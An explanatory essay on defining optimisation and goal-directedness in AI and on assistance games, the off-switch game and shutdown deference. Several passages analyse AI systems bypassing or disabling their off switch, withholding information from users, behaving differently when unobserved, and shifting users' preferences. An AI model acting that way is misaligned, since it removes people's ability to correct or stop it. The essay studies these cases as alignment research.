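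Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Most models did not make full use of their abilities. They all measured each block significantly fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it did not make full use of its abilities.

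The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across the four main tasks, which is some evidence that the score measures a stable trait. But developers have since replaced all of these models with much stronger ones, and the researchers left out reasoning models because they often invented the environment's replies. Everitt and colleagues also note that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which could explain the low scores. A model that takes too few measurements might be pursuing that goal quite faithfully, but the score covers only the goal in the prompt.

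*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines both an agent's behaviour and its internal activity. The researchers first checked what their agent was capable of, then altered its environment and gave it tasks with several goals. Its behaviour was robust to changes that did not make the task harder, and to having to reach an intermediate goal first. But it varied with the difficulty of the task, and irrelevant cues that looked like goals also affected it. Someone scoring behaviour alone could mistake a response to such a cue for the pursuit of a second goal. The researchers also trained probes, simple models used to read a given piece of information from a network's internal activity, to look for information about the goal before and after the agent reasoned about its next move.

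### Swapping a helpful goal for a harmful one

Even if we chose the variables well, ran every experiment and established beyond doubt that a system has a goal, the scores would not show whether that goal is harmful. Suppose the magenta balloon in the grid world is medicine that the triangle is fetching for a patient. The direct path to it has a score of 11.31 for agents and 18.16 for devices. The scores would be the same if the balloon were poison for the same patient, because the calculation uses only the moves and the layout of the grid.

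The same is true of the assistant and the fraudster who share the two-door problem's numbers. Each makes three choices per run, the first two from four options and the last from three, because by then it has reached the limit on questions. Their shared policy is the only optimal one, so each gets the maximum score for its own payoffs, log₂ 4 + log₂ 4 + log₂ 3, or about 5.58 bits. Kenton and colleagues' test would produce the same graph for both, with different node labels.

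An investigator could instead score both machines on the user's or victim's payoffs, and add the minus sign that MacDermott and colleagues left out. A machine that reliably did what was worst for that person would then get a negative score. This would test whether the machine works for or against the person, but the investigator would first need to know the person's utility function. The measures help establish whether a machine is "trying" to do something, as Christiano's definition of alignment requires, but they don't specify "what H wants".

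They could still be useful in comparisons. Suppose a language model uses all its abilities when a user asks it to delete a folder she no longer wants, but makes no effort when a thief asks it to delete one she needs. It would score 1 on the first request and 0 on the second on Everitt and colleagues' measure, although the two tasks have the same form. That difference would be good evidence that the model serves the user, provided the investigator already knew which folder she needed.

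## Can optimisation be defined by its effect on the world instead?

To score how well a goal predicts a machine's choices, an investigator has to propose the goal and decide which choices to count. She could instead ignore the choices and look at what happens to the world. Perhaps optimising just means pushing the world into a rare arrangement. For example, very few of the enormous number of ways to arrange bricks make a house, so if a house appears, something has pushed the bricks into a rare arrangement.

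Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put a number on this idea in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). List every possible outcome in the order the system prefers them, and count those that rank at least as high as the one it reached. Then

optimisation power = log₂(all outcomes / outcomes ranked at least as high)

Suppose a greenhouse has ten valves, each open or shut, which makes 1,024 possible settings. The grower ranks the settings by how well the plants do, with no ties. A controller that uses her ranking and finds the best setting scores log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. If it finds only the eighth best, it scores 7 bits. A saboteur's controller uses the reverse ranking and finds the setting that kills the most plants. It also scores 10 bits, because that setting is one outcome in 1,024.

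The saboteur's controller would score 0 on the grower's ranking, because every setting is at least as good as the one it chose. Valves set at random would average about 1.4. The grower's ranking therefore separates the two controllers, but it has to come from outside the measure, because Yudkowsky lists the ranking as an input. When we don't know the ranking, he suggests inferring what the system prefers from some of the evidence and testing the guess on the rest, which is again the problem of inferring goals from behaviour.

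The other input is how likely each outcome would be if nothing were optimising. One choice is to treat all 1,024 settings as equally likely. But if valves rust shut, and half of all neglected greenhouses end up with every valve closed, a controller that closes them all has achieved very little, even if that is the best setting. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes this input explicit as a default distribution, which describes what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some standard action.

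A high score isn't always evidence of an optimiser either. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined knowing in advance that any optimiser in the area would score at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome would then suggest that no optimiser was present, even though chance alone produces an outcome that good only once in 1,024 tries.

### Bottle caps and livers

In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018), the AI researcher Daniel Filan objected to any definition under which a system optimises a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were missing or did something random. A bottle cap keeps far more water in a bottle than would otherwise stay there, so it would count as optimising for water in the bottle, even though it is only a rigid object that somebody designed for that purpose. Filan credits the example to Abram Demski.

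Filan admitted that Yudkowsky could exclude this case by calling something an optimiser only if no simpler description worked, since "a rigid object of a certain shape" is simpler. Filan's other example was his liver, which is not simple. Without it he would be dead and earning nothing, and there is little else it could do that would make him much richer. Yet it seems wrong to say that his liver is optimising his bank balance.

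Filan added the opposite kind of case in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* (2024). He imagines himself playing Go and choosing his moves carefully to win. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him and will take over if he vanishes or starts to play badly. Removing Filan would make his side more likely to win, so the definition implies that he isn't optimising for a win, although he plainly is.

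### Flint's optimising systems

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines optimisation by where a whole physical system tends to go, rather than by comparing the world with and without the optimiser. An optimising system moves from any configuration in a large set, the basin of attraction, to one in a much smaller target set, and keeps heading there when something disturbs it on the way.

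One of his examples is a team of builders sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. The basin contains all the arrangements with healthy builders and usable materials. The target set contains the arrangements in which a house matches the blueprint. If someone sneaks in at night and removes a few walls, the builders put them back the next day. But a disturbance that kills the builders takes the system out of the basin.

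Another example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It keeps an estimate x and repeatedly replaces it with x − 0.001 · 4x(x² − 2), which moves it downhill on the function (x² − 2)². If x starts at 1, the next estimate is 1.004, and the estimates settle at about 1.414. If someone overwrites the estimate with 3 while the program is running, the next estimate is 2.916, and the program still ends at about 1.414. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after that kind of interference.

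Flint counts every number the computer can store as part of this program's basin, but the basin is smaller than that. A starting estimate of −3 leads to −1.414 instead of 1.414, and a starting estimate of 30 makes the numbers grow without limit. This mistake in the example doesn't affect the definition, since Flint says that every basin has an edge.

Flint does not divide the system into an agent and an environment. A tree keeps growing towards full size after a branch is cut off, but it has no separate part that optimises the rest. Even the DNA, which may look like the controlling part, can do nothing without the cell around it. Flint treats the liver in the same way. Asking whether the liver is the optimiser is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting, because the person, the liver and the economy together form an optimising system for a high bank balance.

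The bottle cap doesn't meet his definition. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, and water that gets out doesn't tend to go back in, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. Filan thinks the definition also handles the Go game correctly, at least if his opponent is weaker than he is.

### Balls, coins and closed rooms

A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley meets Flint's definition. He accepts this and treats optimisation as a matter of degree. A barrier will stop a ball on its own, but a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom will lift it over, so with the robot there, the ball reaches the bottom despite more kinds of disturbance.

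Dovetail, an agent foundations research group, takes much the same view. *Defining optimization*, a page on its wiki, states that there is no accepted formal definition of an optimising system and lists cases that make one hard to find. For the ball, the page proposes to "bite this bullet" and accept that such systems optimise, and it says agents are the more interesting kind of optimiser. It describes the bottle cap without answering the problem. Alex Altair, who leads Dovetail and wrote the wiki, warns in *About this wiki* that its statements about optimisation are opinions, because researchers in this field agree on very little.

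A LessWrong reviewer of Flint's essay thought his definition was too broad. Under it, bacteria optimise for infection and a warming climate optimises for heat, so a theory of "optimisation risk" would have to cover pandemics and global warming along with AI. The reviewer proposed that agency is optimisation plus learning. An agent can steer many different worlds towards its target without knowing in advance which one it is in. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley can't do this, because it depends on that valley being there. The proposal seems right about what makes AI different from a ball, but it brings back the agent and the unknown environment, which Flint had hoped to leave out of his definition.

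An old trick makes anything look like an optimiser by claiming that whatever happened was the goal. If someone tosses 30 coins and claims that a mind wanted exactly the sequence that came up, that mind has 30 bits of optimisation power on Yudkowsky's measure. Yudkowsky replies that describing what the mind wanted takes as many bits as describing the tosses, so the supposed mind explains nothing. Under Flint's definition, the coins don't count as an optimiser because they have no tendency towards that sequence. If someone turns one over, it stays turned over. Dovetail doesn't regard the trick as a serious threat, but thinks a good definition should make clear why it fails.

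Daniel C points out in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025) that the laws of physics are reversible, so two different starting states of a closed system can't end in the same final state. A closed system therefore can't funnel many states into few, and if we track every atom, even the sealed chamber with the builders fails Flint's test. Only part of a system can be funnelled, and the variety it loses must pass to the rest of the system. For example, the builders' work warms the air, so the air's molecules can move in more ways than before.

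The sensible remedy is to track the bricks and ignore the air. But although Flint's definition doesn't require an agent inside the system, someone outside it still has to decide which features of the world count.

### What strong optimisation requires

Dovetail's recent work is mostly about what must be true of a system that optimises strongly. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* explains a theorem that Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published in 2004. Call the initial state of the world X, the action A and the resulting state Y. The theorem measures optimisation by the fall in entropy, ΔH = H(X) − H(Y), where entropy is the average number of bits needed to say which state has occurred. It states that

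ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X; A)

The first term on the right is the largest fall that any policy could achieve without observing X, whatever the probabilities of the initial states. The second is the number of bits that the action reveals about X. For example, ear plugs reduce noise without measuring it, but noise-cancelling headphones have to measure the noise to cancel it.

The post illustrates the theorem with a game. A computer secretly picks one of the 32 strings of five binary digits, all equally likely, and a player enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. A player who sees nothing can lower the entropy of the output from 5 bits to 4.94 at best. A player who sees the first digit can lower it to 4.85, and one who sees all five can copy them, so the output is always 00000 and the entropy is 0.

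In this game ΔH_blind is 1 bit. A blind player achieves it when the computer picks either 00000 or one other string, with equal odds, and the player always enters that other string. A player who can force 00000 when all 32 strings are equally likely lowers the entropy by 5 bits, so their entries must carry at least 4 bits of information about the computer's choice. An observer could infer this from the results alone.

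The results would not show whether 00000 was a good outcome, because entropy depends on how predictable the output is, not on what it means.

*Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) proves a related result for agents that act repeatedly. The environment has n states and m actions, and every possible set of transition probabilities is equally likely at first. Learning an optimal deterministic policy then provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is 20 bits. If the reward depends only on the state, this is because each of the 4¹⁰ policies is equally likely to be optimal, and identifying one of them takes 20 bits.

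The theorem holds for every reward function that isn't constant. An optimal policy for growing the plants in the greenhouse reveals just as much about how the greenhouse works as an optimal policy for killing them.

### Optimisation as search

Filan wanted a definition that would let developers recognise a mesa-optimiser from its code before anyone ran it. Yudkowsky's measure can't do this because it needs an outcome, and applying Flint's usually means running the system and disturbing it.

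*Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, uses the bottle cap as a prominent example and defines an optimiser by its internal workings. Under this definition, a system is an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective that it explicitly represents. The cap, the liver, the ball and the tree are not optimisers, because none of them searches.

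This definition can separate systems that behave identically, such as a two-door device that searches for its plan and one that follows the six-state table. But it is unclear what would count as search, or as an explicit objective, among the billions of numbers in a neural network. In a later review of his own post, Filan wrote that he knew of no definition that would let people tell whether a controller was an optimiser by inspecting it.

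Even a perfect test for search would not separate the assistant from the fraudster. An investigator who could also read the objective would learn more. If the objective were "the victim pays", she would recognise it as bad because she already knows that victims don't want to pay.

### Alignment in Flint's terms

Shah was losing faith in definitions of this sort around then, but he thought Flint's was better than past attempts. In a long comment on the essay, he tried to rebuild the main arguments about AI risk from Flint's definition. He defined a task as an environment with a target set. An object solves the task if adding it to the environment produces an optimising system for that target set. An AI is more general if it solves more tasks and more varied ones.

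As AIs become more general, people will use them for more work, and the systems they form will withstand more kinds of disturbance, including a person trying to turn the AI off. We could therefore end up with systems that reliably move toward a target we didn't want and that we can't redirect. This argument doesn't assume that the machine performs search or stores an objective. Shah, who disliked the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, counted this as an advantage.

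Shah found Flint's framework harder to apply to alignment itself. Christiano's definition of alignment depends on what a system is trying to do, and the framework deliberately leaves out trying, goals and motivation. Shah called this a drawback. He gave the example that if someone asked him to lock puppies in cages, he could do it but wouldn't, and an observer who saw only his behaviour couldn't tell whether he was unwilling or unable.

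Flint suggested starting with a person who is trying to get something done and so already forms an optimising system with her surroundings. An AI is aligned with her, in one sense, if adding it leaves the target set unchanged and helps the system reach that set faster or more reliably. He conceded that this doesn't capture the spirit of Christiano's idea, which he took to be about looking inside an AI and understanding its goals.

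His suggestion does separate the assistant from the fraudster, because it compares each machine with a particular person. The assistant helps the user delete an unwanted folder, which she was going to do anyway, whereas the fraudster takes money that would otherwise have stayed in the victim's account. But people don't always want what they reliably bring about. A smoker who keeps failing to quit ends most days with an empty packet, so a machine that delivered his cigarettes would pass Flint's test.

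Flint's example of the robot and the ball shows that defining optimisation by its effects leaves out what the owner wants. If one sign in the robot's code is flipped, it will carry the ball to the highest point in the valley instead of the lowest, over the same barriers and with the same persistence. An observer can measure how strongly each version optimises and see where it takes the ball, but nothing about the valley, the ball or the robot determines where the owner wanted it. Dovetail's *Our research agenda* includes a bet that safety depends largely on general properties of a system, such as how strong an optimiser it is. Strength does affect how much harm a machine can do, but an owner who wants the ball at the bottom should hope that the original robot is strong and the altered one weak. She has to know which robot she has before she can tell whether its strength is good or bad for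 her.

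## What would tie the hidden objective to what a human wants?

When Shah withdrew his definition, he recommended three principles from *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the original papers on assistance games and the off-switch game. Rohin Shah had summarised the book for his *Alignment Newsletter* in October 2019. In outline, the principles are:

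1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At first, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

The first principle specifies whose variable the machine optimises. The paperclip maximiser fails it because its hidden variable is the number of paperclips, not anyone's preferences. The fraudster and the thief at the cash machine also fail it, although both use a person's behaviour to learn something hidden about her.

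The second principle excludes a machine that treats someone's written version of human preferences as final, like the agent with the mistyped penalty. It requires uncertainty only at the start, so an assistant that has become certain which folder its user wants deleted still qualifies, although one reading of Shah's definition excluded it.

The third principle is about how the latent variable connects to the machine's observations, a connection Shah said his own definition left out. Inverse Reward Design fits this principle, since writing a reward function is one way people reveal what they want.

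Most of the separation between aligned and misaligned agents comes from Russell's first principle, which explicitly mentions human preferences. Russell makes the relation between machine and person part of the design rather than deriving it from facts about optimisation. But what counts as a preference still needs explaining. According to Shah's summary, a person's experiencing self and remembering self may prefer different things, and preferences change over time. Behaviour is also hard to interpret because people are nearly always in the middle of some larger plan. For example, Shah was writing a newsletter rather than considering whether to become a fireman, but he hadn't calculated that writing was the best way to satisfy his preferences.

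The principles also don't settle which humans count. If Harriet's machine serves only her, and she is going to be late to meet Ivan, it might arrange for Ivan to be even later. The machine would be aligned with Harriet in Christiano's sense, even though it acts at Ivan's expense. A machine that weighed everyone's welfare equally might leave its owner to help people who are worse off, so nobody would buy one.

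### The assistance game

The assistance game came three years before the book and gives the principles a mathematical form for one human and one robot. The table applies the definition to the assistant with the two folders.

| Symbol | Meaning | Two-folder problem |
|---|---|---|
| S | states of the world, which both players see | which folders are on the disk |
| Aᴴ, Aᴿ | actions open to the human and to the robot | answer a question; ask, delete a folder or decline |
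| T(s′ \| s, aᴴ, aᴿ) | probability of the next state, given both actions | deleting removes a folder |
| Θ | possible reward parameters θ | she wants the first folder deleted; she wants the second deleted |
| R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | reward that both players receive | −1 to ask; +10 for the right folder; −100 for the wrong one |
| P₀(s, θ) | starting probabilities, which both players know | each folder equally likely |
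| γ | discount on later rewards | 1, so no discount |

Only the human knows θ, but at each step the human and the robot both see the state and each other's actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use coffee as an example to explain the shared reward. A robot that watched someone every morning and adopted her reward function might seek coffee for itself. In the assistance game, the robot is rewarded when she gets her coffee.

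The table doesn't include the 85% accuracy of the user's answers, because that number belongs to her policy.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the game to a POMDP by imagining a coordinator who sees everything except θ. Before each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that lists what to do for each possible θ. The human, who knows θ, applies the rule. As *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains, the human's action then becomes the coordinator's next observation. The coordinator never knows more about θ than the robot does, so some optimal pair of policies depends only on the state of the world and the robot's belief about θ. In most games with private information, a planner has to track everything each player has privately seen. Here only θ is private, which makes the problem much easier.

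However, nobody can program the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede this and leave open how two independent players would arrive at compatible policies. A designer can instead assume that the human follows a fixed policy. The robot's problem is then an ordinary POMDP whose observation model is the designer's guess about how the human behaves.

### Why the human may teach

A person who knows a robot is learning from her has a reason to behave differently. In one example, the robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

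Suppose θ, the value of a paperclip, is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects her to ignore it concludes only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1.00, but the robot concludes, slightly wrongly, that she has no preference and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

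Making one of each is her best choice whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.446 and 0.554. Someone working alone would do it only if θ were exactly 0.5. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if they were alone, but a sensible user in this game has reason to act differently.

To teach well, she has to track what the robot currently believes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* therefore lets her policy depend on the robot's belief as well as on θ. She can compute that belief because she knows the starting probabilities and has seen everything the robot has seen.

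Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested teaching in their navigation task, where a simulated human steers the robot before it acts alone. The value of each place depended on its distance from either 3 or 10 fixed points, each with a hidden weight between −1 and 1.

One kind of simulated human, the expert, took the route with the highest reward. The other, the teacher, gave up some reward to take a route from which the robot could learn more about the weights. On one map, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was and little else. The teacher visited both good areas, and the robot inferred a much more accurate map.

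The researchers compared the two on 500 random sets of weights for each number of points. Robots that learned from the teacher lost less reward when they acted alone and estimated the weights more accurately. The differences were statistically significant on all three measures (p < 0.0001). But the simulated teacher planned its route knowing which inference method the robot used, and real users rarely know that. Hadfield-Menell shows in his thesis that some strategies that work perfectly when human and robot share a code can fail arbitrarily badly when they don't.

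### The off switch

Shutting a machine down is also behaviour, so it is evidence about what the person wants. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot that has a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing its off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or tell the human about the plan and wait for her to let it proceed or switch it off. The robot aims to do whatever is best for her, but only she knows what the plan is worth.

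Suppose the robot thinks the plan is worth 10 to her with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once has an expected value of

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7

If she never makes mistakes, she will allow the plan when it is good and stop it when it is bad. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, which is 2 more than acting.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the other options when the human is perfectly rational. If the robot also thinks the plan could be either good or bad for her, waiting is strictly better. As with listening at the two doors, the information is valuable because it could change the agent's decision.

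Waiting benefits the robot because whether she presses the switch depends on the plan's value. If she pressed it half the time regardless of that value, waiting would be worth only 3.5, and the robot would have as much reason to stop her from pressing it as to protect itself from lightning.

Real people do make mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice with probability ε, whether the plan is good or bad, waiting is worth

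0.9 × (1 − ε) × 10 + 0.1 × ε × (−20) = 9 − 11ε

This falls below 7 once ε exceeds 2/11, or about 18%, and the robot then does better by going ahead without her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a different model, in which people err more often when less is at stake, but the trade-off is the same. They say, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not give the child an off switch.

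More confidence makes the robot less tolerant of mistakes. If it puts the chance that the plan is bad at 1% instead of 10%, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1ε, so it should wait only if she errs less than about 2% of the time. A robot that is certain the plan is good should wait only if she never errs.

More uncertainty isn't always better, because a robot with no idea what its user wants can't propose useful plans. In the simulations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding more uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more plans to choose from. Waiting must also not reduce the payoff too much. In the example, a robot with an infallible user would still bypass her if asking reduced the payoff by more than 2.

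A designer could also get a machine to accept shutdown without relying on uncertainty. One way is to reward it for being switched off, though it might then try to get switched off. An earlier approach, which "The Off-Switch Game" credits to Soares and colleagues, adjusts the utility function to make up for what the machine loses by shutting down. At best, this makes the machine indifferent between disabling the switch and turning itself off, whereas the off-switch game gives it a positive reason to leave the decision to the human.

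### The game ends too early

Shah's main criticism of the off-switch game was that it ends as soon as the human has decided. In reality, a robot that is still running can keep learning. It might disable its switch, do nothing risky while it watches the human, and act once it understands what she wants.

Suppose, in the example above, that switching the robot off is permanent, but that a robot which found out the plan was bad could do another job worth 3 to her. Disabling the switch and finding out whether the plan is good would be worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 3 = 9.3, compared with 9 for waiting, so the robot would bypass her even though she never makes mistakes.

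Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had raised the same possibility in their conclusion, where they list as an important limitation that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Shah didn't find the result obviously bad, because the robot does nothing until it knows how to be useful. He thought really bad outcomes would require the robot to become confident in the wrong reward. That is a reasonable defence of this particular robot, but the person at the switch can't distinguish it from a robot that is waiting for its own purposes.

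### When the machine knows things the human doesn't

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant about the plan. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and lets each player see only part of the situation. In its main example, a user asks an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant writes code that is equally likely to suit either version, and only the assistant knows which one it suits. It can run the code, ask her whether to run it, or discard it. The table gives the payoff to both of them if the code runs. If it doesn't, both get 0.

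| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0, running it is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2, so she agrees. The average payoff is 1.

They can do better if the assistant runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code. When it asks, she can then infer that it has written new-version code. She agrees on version 2.0, for a payoff of 5, and refuses on version 1.0. The old-version code yields 3 or −1, which averages 1. The average payoff across all cases is 7/4, the highest any pair of policies can achieve.

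The assistant therefore bypasses its off switch half the time, even though it has exactly the same payoff as the user and the user is perfectly rational. In a quarter of cases it runs old-version code on a new computer, and the user would have stopped it if she had known.

Telling the human more can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, Garber and colleagues first let the human see only the first digit of the version number, and the assistant's best policy is always to ask her. When she can see the whole number, the best policy is to ask about only one of the two types of code. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, so she is better off even though she makes fewer of the decisions.

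Always deferring is optimal if the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, or if the assistant can tell her everything it has seen. But a channel that carries only a few messages can also reduce deference. These effects appear even when the human ignores what she could infer from the assistant's choice to ask. In that case, giving her more information can lower the average payoff, which could give the assistant a reason to keep her less informed.

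Garber and colleagues argue that policies that maximise the human's payoff by definition can still be worrying, because a payoff function may not express everything she cares about. They leave open how often their examples resemble real situations, and they assume that asking carries no penalty and that the game lasts one round. Even so, the file example rules out judging alignment by whether a machine accepts shutdown, because a machine that avoids shutdown may be doing exactly what its user would want, and one that accepts it may only be following a reward for doing so.

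### Assistance games at scale

Researchers had until then solved assistance games only on small grids with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues at Berkeley tried a much larger game based on Minecraft. A human builds a house from a blueprint, and an assistant that can't see the blueprint tries to help. The space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with more than 20,000 possible actions. Each correct change to a block earns both players 1 point, and each incorrect change loses them 1.

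They first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, which did well when the assistant knew the blueprint but failed when it didn't. Early in training, the assistant that didn't know the blueprint usually put blocks in the wrong place, so it learned to build almost nothing.

Their own algorithm separates working out the goal from choosing what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network learns to predict the blueprint and the human's next action, and the search uses those predictions to choose the assistant's actions. The researchers tested the assistants with a simulated human on houses that hadn't appeared in training.

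| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Basic PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero without search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

To get the best result from PPO, the researchers rewarded the assistant only for blocks that it placed correctly. They warn that this could be dangerous, because an assistant that gets no reward for the human's work might stop her from building so that it can place the blocks itself. This small change to the reward was meant only to help the algorithm learn, but it would break the first principle.

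The assistant also needs a model of how people build. The researchers recorded five people over 18 sessions and compared eight models. Simulated humans that only maximised reward predicted real actions poorly and worked much too fast. One finished 99% of the house in ten minutes, by which time real people had finished 80%. A model that imitated the recordings predicted people's actions well but finished only 41%. The researchers chose a combination of imitation and planning, which finished 75%.

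With that model as the simulated human, they compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, which resembles an early stage in training chatbots. The imitator reduced the human's actions from 245 to 241, and AssistanceZero reduced them to 179. Real participants then built the same house with different helpers and rated each from 1 to 5. The imitator averaged 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and an expert human 4.0. Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They liked how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the other misplaced ones.

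These results are good evidence that researchers can solve assistance games with huge numbers of goals, which many had doubted. But every house had a blueprint, so the training program could check each block against it. There is no equivalent for what a person wants from life, or even from most conversations. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models on written descriptions of tasks, with one model playing the user and another judging whether the assistant has completed the task. The judge would replace the blueprint, and the assistant would learn to satisfy the judge's interpretation of the description.

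*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) takes a step in this direction with assistance games played in conversation. The user, played by a language model, has a hidden intent, and the assistant can either ask for clarification or take an action that ends the exchange. To make the test more realistic, the researchers give the assistant an internal model of the user that differs from the simulated user it talks to.

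Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study an assistant that helps a human over many rounds, while the human's preference can change between rounds. They measure the human and assistant's joint shortfall rather than the assistant's alone. They also require the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before the first round, so the assistant can't influence it. Outside such models, an assistant might change what the human wants. Russell gives the example of a social media algorithm that makes its users' tastes more extreme because extreme tastes are easier to predict.

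### What a trained assistant pursues

All these results describe a machine that maximises the shared reward. Engineers can ensure this by writing a program that computes expected values and picks the highest, but a trained network may have learned to pursue something else. Shah objected that Russell's book gives the impression that a machine with the right objective would be safe, at least with one human and one robot. He expected further problems, including inner alignment, which means getting a trained system to pursue the objective its developers trained it on. Shah thought this problem might not arise if AI developed through the conceptual breakthroughs that Russell expected. It does arise for systems produced by large-scale training, as the leading ones now are.

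The Minecraft assistant shows that a finished system can work very differently from the model behind it. During training, the network predicted the blueprint and the search planned with those predictions. The last row of the table shows that the trained network does just as well when it picks its moves without the search. It may still keep track of what the human is building, but no step in the program computes the expected shared reward and chooses the best action. The assistance game describes how the researchers trained the network, but that doesn't mean the network has the game's objective.

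Suppose the humans in training had always broken misplaced blocks immediately. A network whose objective was to build the right house would then behave much like one whose objective was to avoid having its blocks broken. They would behave differently with a user who looked away, because mistakes she didn't notice wouldn't count against the second objective. Both networks could be uncertain about the blueprint and learn about it from her behaviour.

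Alex Turner raised a related problem in *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*. A machine that serves a particular person has to identify that person in its own model of the world. Its designers would have to specify whom they mean before the machine has formed that model, and the model may not divide the world up as they do. If the machine picks out something slightly different, it will serve the "preferences" of that thing instead. Turner worried that Russell's approach requires getting many components right.

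He preferred a machine that estimates how highly a person would rate each action after long consideration and takes the highest-rated one. He expected errors in these estimates to do less damage, because the machine isn't searching for ways to maximise a long-term reward. A commenter replied that somebody would still have to specify what counts as long consideration and which version of the person it should start from, so the proposal might not be much more robust.

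Russell wrote his principles for people who design machines. Designers can apply them by, for example, having the assistant share the user's reward instead of rewarding it for its own blocks. An investigator with a finished network has a harder task, because to check the first principle she would have to know both what the network pursues and what the user wants. The third principle is easier to test, since she can vary the user's answers and see whether the machine's actions change to match. But the fraudster would pass that test, because it also acts on the answers it gets.

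## What goes wrong when the evidence about the human misleads or runs out?

A machine that follows Russell's third principle learns what people want from what they do, so it needs an observation model, which is an assumption about how the two are connected. A mistake in this model can do a great deal of harm.

The two-door problem gives a sense of how much. The agent listens twice, opens a door if the signals agree, and expects to average 2.975, because it assumes that each signal is right 85% of the time. Suppose someone has wired its microphones the wrong way round, so that each signal is right only 15% of the time. The signals agree as often as before, but they now agree on the tiger's door in 72.25% of runs and on the safe door in 2.25%. The plan's true value is

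0.0225 × 10 − 0.7225 × 100 − 2 ≈ −74.0

If the signals are pure noise, both point to the safe door in a quarter of runs and to the tiger's door in another quarter, so the plan's expected value is −24.5.

| True accuracy of each signal | How often two signals agree | Value the agent expects | True value of its plan | Best possible value for an agent that knew the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 74.5% | 2.975 | 2.975 | 2.975 |
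| 50% | 50% | 2.975 | −24.5 | 0 |
| 15% | 74.5% | 2.975 | −74.0 | 2.975 |

The hidden state, the payoffs and the agent's policy are the same in every row. Reversed signals carry as much information as accurate ones, so an agent that knew they were reversed would open the other door, but an agent that doesn't know would do better with random signals.

It might also notice noise, because over many runs its signals would agree only half the time. It can't detect the reversed wiring that way, since the signals agree exactly as often as its model predicts. It would discover the error only by meeting the tiger, and a machine that is learning what a person wants may never get such a clear correction. An assistant that takes sarcasm literally could become more confident in its plan each time a user calls the plan brilliant.

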